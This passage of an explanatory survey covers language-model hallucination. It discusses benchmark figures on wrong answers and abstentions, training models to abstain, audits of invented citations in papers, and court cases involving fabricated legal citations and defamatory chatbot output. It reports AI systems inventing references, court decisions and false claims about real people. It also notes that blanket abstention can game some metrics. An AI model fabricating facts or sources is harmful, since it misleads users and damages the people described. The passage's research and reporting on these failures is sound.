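"Inevitable", then, means that no program can answer every possible question correctly, which is also true of ordinary software. This result doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong about the questions people ask, or that it must give a false answer where it could have abstained. The singleton bound does give a rate, but publications seldom appear only once in the training data, as Kalai and Vempala noted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). So neither computability theory nor this bound makes invented publications, the best-known kind of fabrication, inevitable.

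### How often leading models are wrong

To find out how often models are wrong, researchers need tests that count wrong answers separately from abstentions. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched one called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It consists of difficult factual questions and produces three main figures:

- *Accuracy* is the percentage of questions that the model gets right.
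- The *index*, now called the net score, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Abstentions don't change it.
- The *hallucination rate* is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, according to Artificial Analysis, and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that quotes the company's results. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore answered 57 correctly, gave wrong answers to about 37 (86% of the other 43), and abstained on about 6. This matches the index score of 20 that Artificial Analysis reports, since 57 − 37 = 20.

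According to the blog post's summary, GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, an open model with a rate of 28%. These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions each model failed to answer correctly, and that number of questions differed between the two models. If GLM-5.2 had answered 40% of the questions correctly, for example, it would have been wrong on about 17% of the total, a bit less than half of GPT-5.5's share.

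Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers for other models too. The last three columns below come from this calculation, using results from before the company revised the test.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

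Claude Fable 5.1 has a much higher hallucination rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in every hundred questions it got only about two more wrong and twelve more right. Its rate is higher mainly because the rate is calculated only over the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and Claude Fable 5.1 had fewer of those. A model's hallucination rate therefore rises when it learns the answers to questions on which it used to abstain, even if it makes no new mistakes.

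A low rate can mislead as well, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small could answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have abstained on most of them.

The net score is harder to raise in this way, and it has improved quickly. When the test was new, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached 33, and Artificial Analysis then recorded 44 for GPT-6 Astra.

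Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on the revised test, with 79% of its answers right, so it was wrong on at most 21% of the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67%, and the revision may account for some of the rise. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most 4% of the questions, whatever its accuracy. Unlike MiniCPM5-1B, it is one of the strongest general models, which is further evidence that a capable model needn't invent an answer when it lacks one. However, the rate alone isn't enough to work out how many questions it left unanswered.

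### Asking about things that don't exist

Exam-style questions all have answers, but users also ask about things they have misremembered or that never existed. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 23 models on such questions in *PHANTOMBENCH*. Their software recombined parts of real names and terms into new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Dock Hill miners' strike", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, leaving 62,411. A language model then classified each reply as an abstention or not.

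These are the percentages of replies about invented terms that did not abstain.

| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 14% | 33% | 3% | 6% |
| What does it mean? | 26% | 87% | 33% | 42% |
| When did it originate? | 1% | 69% | 12% | 14% |
| Where did it originate? | 4% | 85% | 16% | 27% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, almost never confirmed that an invented term existed when a user asked directly, but it often answered as if the term were real when the question assumed the term existed.

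The figures for meaning probably overstate fabrication. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so someone who had never heard of "levamisole dermatitis" could sensibly explain it as a skin reaction to the drug. Dates and places can't be inferred from a term's words in this way, yet Gemini 3.6 Flash supplied a place of origin for more than a quarter of the invented terms.

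Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four questions about invented terms, but better on all four about invented events, works and places. When asked what invented terms meant, Llama's 70-billion-parameter model failed to abstain 51% of the time, about twice as often as the much smaller Llama model in the table.

The models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on common, real ones, so part of their success came from answering less often overall. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstentions closely and found false claims in 11 of them. A model might, for instance, decline to describe an invented train crash and then offer details of another incident that never happened.

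One study found that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain correctly when asked about invented things, probably because the search finds nothing. Rare things that do exist are harder, since a search may return a few weak matches. The models' abstention rates on invented things correlated strongly with their rates on rare real things (0.78) and much more weakly with their rates on common ones (0.31).

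### Training models to abstain

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that rewarding correct answers but not abstention in training steadily teaches a model not to abstain. The obvious remedy is to change the reward, as TruthRL does by giving separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also vary the reward with the confidence threshold, t, that a user sets. A correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and abstaining scores 0. With a threshold of 85%, the rewards are 0.15, −0.85 and 0. This is the guessing rule on a different scale, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above the threshold.

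Their early experiments directly tested the incentive view. They trained one version of each of three small models with this reward and another with an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They scored both versions with the threshold rule on two sets of questions. The new reward produced better scores in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question, so what developers reward clearly affects how much a model guesses. But only one of the six scores was above zero. In the other five cases, the model would have scored slightly higher by never answering.

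The main experiment compared four variants of reinforcement learning with an approach that leaves the answering model unchanged. A separately trained *selector* reads the question and the proposed answer, estimates the probability that the answer is right, and replaces it with "I don't know" if the estimate is too low. A less compute-intensive alternative had the original model judge whether its own answer was true, then adjusted the model's confidence to match its accuracy on other questions.

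They trained all the systems on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and also tested them on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Each system used Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, without search. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The percentages are calculated from the reported shares of questions answered and of answers that were wrong. The systems abstained on the remaining questions.

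| System | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | NQ-Open: right | NQ-Open: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45% | 34% | 15% | 42% |
| Best variant of reinforcement learning | 22% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Original model with its own confidence check | 16% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| Original model with the selector | 26% | 4% | 5% | 4% |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the wrong answers, but it also removed about half of the right ones. On TriviaQA, it removed nearly one right answer for every wrong answer it prevented. The selector was better at both preventing wrong answers and keeping right ones. The differences between the four variants of reinforcement learning changed from one training run to the next, so none was reliably best.

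This training method is probably part of the difficulty. For each question, the software samples several responses and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. If every response is a wrong answer, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The model can therefore learn to abstain only if it already abstains some of the time. The training was also short, at 504 questions per run, so a larger effort might succeed where this one didn't.

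Neither approach transferred well. On NQ-Open, little more than half of the answers the selector let through were right, far short of either threshold, so the system scored below one that never answers. Part of the shortfall came from grading software that accepted only listed wordings. Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 responses that the software had marked wrong and found that 40 were right, but they hadn't picked these at random, so the true share of grading errors is unknown. After they corrected the reviewed cases, the selector's score on NQ-Open was still slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero.

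The models also barely adjusted to the stated stakes. When the threshold in the prompt rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered by the variant in the table fell by only two percentage points. The drop was about the same for a variant whose reward had ignored the stated threshold. The training had made the model less likely to answer, but had hardly taught it to take into account how much a wrong answer mattered.

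## Who answers for fabricated statements in practice

No training or retrieval method yet eliminates fabrication. On the answerability view, fabricated statements will probably spread wherever nobody checks the text or takes responsibility for it. Someone who sees hallucination as ordinary error can reply that people have always worked with unreliable tools. Although a model can't answer for what it writes, a lawyer who signs a brief can, and so can an airline that puts a chatbot on its website.

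Scientific papers and court filings are good tests of this reply because both have named people who are responsible for every line and depend on references that anyone can look up. If having a responsible person were enough to prevent fabrication, invented references should be rare in both.

### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched about 2.5 million papers for references to works that don't exist. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. The rest came from PubMed Central, a collection of published medical and biological papers.

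The researchers searched for each reference's title in two large databases of academic works and found 95.1% of them. Many of the others weren't academic works, or software had misread their titles. A language model set the non-academic ones aside and extracted the titles again, and a second search left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers then searched Google Scholar and kept only the references they still couldn't verify.

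An unmatched reference may still point to a real work. Authors garbled titles and cited obscure works long before ChatGPT, and the share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that earlier share as ordinary error and counted only the excess.

| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated share invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
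| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (a 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

The data end in August 2025. The researchers estimate that the four collections took in 146,932 invented references that year, assuming the trend continued until December. That number is less exact than it looks because nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they examined one paper in ten and evidently scaled up the result.

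They call the estimate conservative because they forgave misspellings and checked only titles. It may also be low because they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so a fabricated reference that had already been copied from paper to paper could be counted as real.

Most of the invented references come from papers that look normal and have only a few bad references. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The share in which at least half the references were unmatched rose by about 2 points on SSRN and by less than 0.2 points elsewhere. This is what one would expect if authors accept a model's suggestions without looking them all up.

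### What the audit can attribute to models

Because the method measures an excess across millions of references, it can't show whether a model invented any particular one. The total would also include references that were harder to match after 2022 for any other reason.

The case for blaming models rests on timing and writing style. The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that add citations automatically. On arXiv, papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references, as did fields with more AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). Careless authors may also use models most, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the carelessness the models caused. Still, it is hard to think of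 another change since 2022 that would make authors cite so many nonexistent titles.

The published rates are far below those in laboratory tests. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, 19.9% to 91.4% of the references that models gave researchers were invented. Authors may be catching most of the invented references, or they may take only a few references from models. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, though the first would support the view that human checking works.

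A search for titles also misses cases where authors cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't make. Zhao and colleagues think this problem is more common than invented titles.

### Who cites them and who catches them

Authors who cited invented works tended to be newcomers. On arXiv, the last author on such a paper had 62% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers, and on SSRN 73% fewer. By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in output. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented citations than papers by large teams.

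The invented references often listed invented authors. When the names belonged to real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those credited in genuine references, and they more often had male names. This fits the finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's default refusal, though the audit didn't test that explanation.

Moderators and journals caught few of the invented references. Among 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, the rate of invented references reached 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted papers. But moderators don't check reference lists systematically, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references got through. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. That figure excludes any papers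 that editors rejected because of their references, so journals may do somewhat better than it suggests. Rates were lower in the most influential journals and higher in the least influential, but didn't clearly vary with influence across the many journals in between.

These results support the answerability view's claim about checking better than its claim about standing behind a text, since every one of these papers had authors who were responsible for it. Small teams have fewer people who might notice a strange title, and newcomers know less of the literature, although both groups may simply use models more.

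Checking citations may also get harder. A growing number of Google Scholar entries exist only because other papers cite the title, so an author who looks up an invented title there may find it listed.

### Why readers miss fabrications

Invented references are among the easiest fabrications to detect. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and checked 69,557 citations. When at least three models gave the same citation, the chance that it was accurate rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. Software given only the text of a reference could also detect many of the fabricated ones, partly because they listed fewer authors. Many invented references can therefore be filtered out with little effort, but someone needs a reason to do it.

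Fluent text seems to remove that reason. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people multiple-choice questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy and were worse than the model's own probabilities at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

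When the researchers then varied the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's judgements became more accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though some still accepted its wrong answers.

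Readers do respond to warnings, but most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected carried no hedge. A general notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" doesn't help a reader decide which sentence to check. The experiments measured how people judge the text in front of them, however, and a lawyer or scientist with access to a database can also check a statement there.

### Making authors responsible

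Publishers have mostly responded by stating that authors are responsible. In January 2023, arXiv announced that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were generated, and that a language model can't be listed as an author. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, adopted similar rules for its 2026 meeting and also required authors to disclose their use of models. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, nevertheless reported more than 50 hallucinations in papers for that meeting. It reported 100 more in papers accepted by NeurIPS, another leading conference, in 2025.

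Many Wikipedia editors are anonymous, so the site can't rely on named authors to answer for fabricated statements. In August 2025, its editors agreed that administrators could quickly delete a page that showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed a model's output, such as references to nonexistent works. Administrators can apply this rule without finding out who was at fault.

Outside science, the consequences depend heavily on whose work contains the fabrications. In 2025 Deloitte repaid part of its fee of about A$440,000 for an Australian government report after an academic noticed invented references. The same year, a professor at the University of Hong Kong resigned as associate dean over AI-generated references. US officials, by contrast, played down the fake citations in a prominent government report on children's health.

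### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,184 cases

Courts have much stronger powers than publishers. They can fine a lawyer or stop the lawyer from practising. In most cases, an opposing side also has a strong reason to check the citations.

In the first well-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight, and in March 2023 his lawyers cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca* that one lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did the research and writing but wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it only for style, "basically looking for a flow". Schwartz looked for the full text of one decision and couldn't find it, but still presented it to the court.

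Avianca's lawyers reported within two weeks that they couldn't find the decisions. Mata's lawyers kept defending them until late May. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" and that these two had acted in bad faith. The penalty was $5,000. The lawyer who signed the document had been fully accountable for it from the start, but that had not led anyone to read the cases.

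Three years later, the fabrications are harder to spot. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists 16 fabricated quotations in one brief, nearly all attributed to real decisions. The brief also said that a real decision had reversed a penalty when it had upheld it. Checking that the cited cases existed would not have exposed these errors. The court fined the lawyer $2,500.

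Elrod's court had earlier considered requiring anyone filing a document to certify that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea, partly because lawyers already had a duty to be accurate. Other courts have been less confident in existing rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* reports that in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), another appeals court held that lawyers' duties "apply no matter the tools attorneys use". The lawyer in that case had used a product sold for legal research.

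Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. At the end of 2025 the database had about 712 decisions, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By May 2026 it had 1,398. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports 2,184 on 10 October.

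Of those, 1,492 are from the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. About one in five of the lawyers' entries records a professional sanction. Many other entries in the database are only warnings.

These figures don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many fabrications go unnoticed. Lawyers use AI more than they did, and judges now look for fake cases. The numbers might have risen even faster without sanctions, but three years of fines and bad publicity have not made every lawyer check their citations.

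Fabrications also get past people whose job is to catch them. In May 2026, Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having relied on invented material. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that didn't exist. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search. Lee (2026) had by then counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

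### When the company has to answer

People described in a false AI-generated statement usually did not choose to use the text, unlike a lawyer who files an invented case. Wolf River Electric, an American firm, lost customers after Google's AI-generated search results stated that it had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the firm tried Google's tools for correcting the results without success and sued for defamation.

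The clearest ruling against a company came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. This was wrong, because the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, which Rivers, the tribunal member, called "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

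The chatbot's reply had included a link to the page with the correct policy, but this did not protect the company. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The chatbot may not have been a language model, although commentators often treat the case as one about hallucination. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release.

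An American court reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it generated a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026) describes three independent grounds for the ruling: Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, he hadn't shown any recoverable damages, and a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating facts. Riehl knew ChatGPT's limitations, had seen repeated warnings and had decided that the claim was false.

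That last ground implies that if warnings mean no reasonable reader would take the output as factual, then legally nobody has asserted anything, even though people use the product to find things out. The answerability view makes a similar claim about the text, but here the claim helps the company. Tedone doubts that the reasoning will hold as people come to trust chatbots more. This ground may also matter less than it seems, since Walters would have lost on either of the others.

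A German court has already rejected a similar defence. Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above search results, confused two publishers with other companies and described them as known for dubious business practices, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Munich court answered that the overview was "a self-contained statement", as Connor reports for Deutsche Welle, and that nothing in it indicated it might be unreliable. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. Zeller, in *German Court Rules That Google Is Liable for False Statements*, dates this preliminary ruling to 28 May 2026. Google said it would appeal.

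The three courts applied different laws to different facts, so their rulings don't strictly conflict. But a company seems more likely to be held responsible when it presents the text as its own information than when it offers a general tool with warnings. Most fabrications come from general tools and tend to reach one person at a time. Tedone points out that English defamation law requires serious harm, which is hard to show when only one reader saw the statement and didn't believe it.

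### Blame or repair

Courts can and often do make somebody bear the consequences of a false claim, and they can sometimes force a correction, as in Munich. But they can't supply reasons for the claim afterwards. Mata's lawyers were answerable for the document they had signed, but they couldn't produce the decisions it cited when Castel ordered them to, because those decisions didn't exist.

A signature improves the text only if the person signing checks it first. The reader then has a person with evidence who will defend the claim, as the answerability view requires, and it matters little that a model wrote the first draft. The accuracy camp is right that this can happen, and Elrod accepts that AI can help lawyers who use it carefully. But the counts from courts and journals show that many people sign without checking, and responsibility for those documents only means that someone is blamed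 afterward.

Even blaming lawyers for fabricated citations doesn't reliably get the errors fixed. Masnick describes lawyers who, after being caught citing fake cases, filed a corrected brief with more of them. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the legal claims they had supported, which the court treated as a cover-up. Judges have responded by rewarding candour. Elrod's court would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge in a Delaware case fined two lawyers $3,000 but spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. This is humane, but it rewards lawyers for taking responsibility for an unchecked brief, when the reader needed someone to check it.

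Liability prevents more errors when it falls on whoever can change the system. A lawyer who gets fined may be more careful next time, but the chatbot will still generate fake cases for the next customer. After Moffatt complained, Air Canada noted the error so that it could update its chatbot, and an update could protect every later customer. *Walters* gives the developer of a general chatbot much less reason to correct errors, because on one of its three grounds a sufficiently prominent warning can replace a correction.

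## How each view would change evaluation and mitigation

Whether a change to a chatbot counts as an improvement depends on how developers score its replies. The table scores the five replies about Kalai's dissertation in three ways. Plain accuracy gives 1 point for the right title and 0 for anything else. The penalised score is the same, except that a wrong title loses 1 point. The support score depends only on the source. A reply gets 1 point if it cites a document that confirms the title it gives, 0 if it cites nothing, and −1 if the document doesn't exist or doesn't confirm that title.

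| Reply | Plain accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Checkable support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Right title, real report cited | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Right title, no source | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C. Right title, invented interview cited | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| D. Wrong title, no source | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| E. "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty separates D from E but doesn't lower C, which ties for first on both accuracy scores. C comes last on support, below even the wrong title. That order is defensible because an invented source gives readers a false reason to stop checking. But the support score gives a right title and a wrong one the same mark when neither has a source, and it would give full marks to a chatbot that copied the other title from Microsoft's website.

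The incentive view needs no separate score for C, because its theory already counts C as an error. A grader who checked the interview as well as the title would give C −1, though this takes more work than comparing titles with an answer key.

The views would then disagree mainly about B. On the incentive view, B is as good as A. On the answerability view, B is worse because the reader has nothing to check and nobody to ask. For Fisher, who defends a version of the indifference view, the comparison depends on whether the model assessed the title before giving it, and evaluators can't determine that by scoring a single reply.

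### Whether the model was in a position to answer

One way to judge B is to ask whether the model could have known the title. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a test on this idea, which they published in September 2026. It has 3,000 questions, 750 of each type:

- *Invented things*, such as people, places and scientific concepts that don't exist.
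- *Recent events* that happened after the model's training data ends.
- *Obscure facts* that are true and documented but rarely mentioned.
- *Missing values*. The model receives a made-up document, such as a medical or financial one, in which a redaction mark replaces the value it has to give.

Fourteen models answered without search tools or step-by-step reasoning. Software labelled each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified right answer or an unqualified wrong one. The overall score runs from 0 to 1:

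score = 0.30 · R + 0.45 · H + 0.25 · C

R is the share of replies that abstain or hedge, and H is the share that are not unqualified falsehoods. C measures calibration by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often its unqualified answers are right.

Leaving calibration aside, an abstention scores 0.75, an unqualified right answer 0.45 and an unqualified wrong answer 0. Ordinary grading would put the right answer above "I don't know". The reversal is not a problem for questions about invented things and missing values, which have no right answer to give. It is harder to defend for obscure facts. The models gave unqualified right answers to 23.6% of those questions, and a model that had learned the fact got the same credit as one that had guessed it, because the test scores a reply against what the model was likely to know rather than what it knew.

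Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. When the researchers put the missing values back into 259 of the documents, the models gave the right value 99.2% of the time, so poor reading doesn't explain the low scores. GPT-5.4-mini got every one of the restored values right but ranked twelfth overall.

The restored documents are also evidence against the claim that models are generally indifferent. In 95.8% of matched pairs, the model withheld the value when it was missing and gave it when it was present, so its answer depended on the evidence provided. Scores on questions about invented things varied much more between models, from 0.11 to 0.93. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on missing values but tenth on invented things, so developers need to test for both.

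The ranking is less secure. People who checked 560 replies found that the software had undercounted abstentions and hedges by about 14 percentage points on average, and by less for Claude models than for the others. The four Claude models still ranked highest under the human labels. A model that refused every question would also get full marks for R and H, so the test is only useful alongside questions that models should answer.

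### Errors in how facts fit together

An answer can misrepresent a subject even if every sentence in it is true, for instance by leaving out the most important works. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Boudourides, 2026) is about failures of this kind, in which a model distorts the relations between concepts, people or publications. "Structural" here describes the output, not what caused it or whether it was justified.

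Boudourides asked GPT-4.1-mini, without retrieval, to reconstruct parts of three reference sources. The first was the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. The model's output looked like thesaurus entries, but 71% of the items did not appear in the sample from the original. Roget used the heading "Dextrality" for right-handedness, while the model filled it with words for skill, such as "adroitness" and "nimble". Those words belong together, so a reader would have to compare the entry with the original to see that the whole entry is about the wrong subject.

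The other two tests are harder to interpret. For philosophers born between 1800 and 1850, about 90% of the influences the model named appeared in neither of two public databases. The databases are incomplete, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model was wrong. In one case, the database listed Bernard Bolzano as an influence on Carl Stumpf, while the model named Franz Brentano, who was Stumpf's teacher.

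Boudourides also asked the model which later works cite each of 50 papers related to COVID-19. A bibliographic database listed 638 citing works. The model named 53, none of which matched, and left the list empty for 36 of the papers. Boudourides counts all 638 as omissions. But a model that can't look anything up is very unlikely to know who has cited a paper, so an empty list is arguably its best reply, and Şenol and colleagues would presumably count it as restraint.

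The idea is therefore better than the evidence for it so far. Checking facts one at a time would have caught many of the failures that Boudourides measured, such as wrong birth dates. Boudourides acknowledges that one measure that might have shown whether the model gave minor concepts too much prominence depended mostly on the length of each list.

### What regulators ask for

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that regulators have inherited a narrow idea of hallucination as inaccuracy. The European Union's AI Act requires accuracy only from systems it classes as high-risk, in areas such as employment and law enforcement. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. These rules suit stored records, but a chatbot may generate a different sentence each time someone asks the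 same question. In the United States, proposed laws on algorithmic accountability treat accuracy as one part of a system's "performance". According to Li and colleagues, neither approach deals with text that is accurate but one-sided, flattering or manipulative.

Li and colleagues also describe an "accuracy paradox": as a model becomes more accurate, people trust it more and check it less, so its remaining errors and biases may do more harm. This is plausible, but some of their evidence doesn't bear on it directly. For example, in an experiment with 54 people, those who wrote with a language model engaged less with the task than those who wrote without one, but the experiment didn't compare models of differing accuracy. Li and colleagues also count flattery, bias and oversimplification as hallucination, so accuracy can't measure everything they mean by the term.

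Accuracy rules cover the most obvious harms. For example, a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself and received an invented story that he had murdered his children. The story's inaccuracy is reason enough to object, without any wider concept, and the privacy group noyb has complained about OpenAI on this ground.

Li and colleagues would keep accuracy as one standard among several. They want models to express uncertainty, abstain when appropriate and show where their claims come from. They also want regulators to assess how a system affects what people believe and how varied its sources are.

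Users seem to share some of these concerns. For *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people write prompts in a session designed to bring out hallucinations, then rate the output on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, they rated factual accuracy at 0.34, the ability to verify sources at 0.18 and freedom from misleading presentation at 0.09. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were true, so these ratings are only users' impressions.

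The scale also covers how well a chatbot responds to correction. Müller and colleagues point out that a model that appears to correct a mistake may simply be agreeing with the user. A good test has to distinguish the two.

### What a test of repair would measure

Suppose a chatbot correctly names Carnegie Mellon as Kalai's university but dates his dissertation to 2002. It then concludes that he finished a year after a colleague who graduated in 2001. If a user points out that the title page is dated 2001, the chatbot should withdraw both the date and the comparison but keep the university. It should also keep Carnegie Mellon if a user wrongly says the university was Harvard.

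In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records the reasons for each conclusion and revises the conclusion when those reasons fail. A language model has no such record unless developers add one, but researchers have tested whether models can perform some of these functions without one.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models take back their own errors without prompting. They collected false answers that the same model could identify as false when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City but answer a separate question about her birthplace correctly. They then let the model continue writing after the false answer. Three small models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

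Yang and Jia trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers on other questions. On the models' own answers, it predicted whether a model would retract an answer better than whether the answer was true. When they pushed a model's hidden state in the "wrong answer" direction, the model retracted more than 70% of its answers, including correct ones. The models therefore seem to have kept many false answers because their internal state at the time resembled the one that accompanies a correct answer, which is closer to an honest mistake than to indifference. The study excluded reasoning models, which often retract what they have written.

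*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested what happens to a model's conclusion when one of the reasons for it is withdrawn. In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so if the user withdraws B's priority, B should still win on score.

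Ten open-weight models all chose correctly at first. After a reason for the answer was withdrawn, they kept the answer only 46.7% of the time when it was still right, but they were correct 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed. Many evidently dropped the conclusion along with the reason. A test that only checked whether models change their answers after a correction would have missed this and rated them highly.

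Letting the models write a brief explanation raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. For the five models that received further instructions, a reminder to consider the remaining evidence added about 9 points. Training the same five on the task brought all of them to about 99%, but added an average of only 2 to 6 points on other kinds of problems. This fits the incentive view's claim that models learn what training rewards, though it also shows that they may learn it narrowly.

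Errors are harder to repair when a model saves its conclusions. Many AI agents keep notes between sessions, so a conclusion drawn from a false fact can stay in memory after the fact is corrected. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of 24 facts about a fictional supply chain and later corrected the six that were wrong. Agents that still had an outdated conclusion in memory answered 90.7% of the test questions correctly. Removing the outdated conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%.

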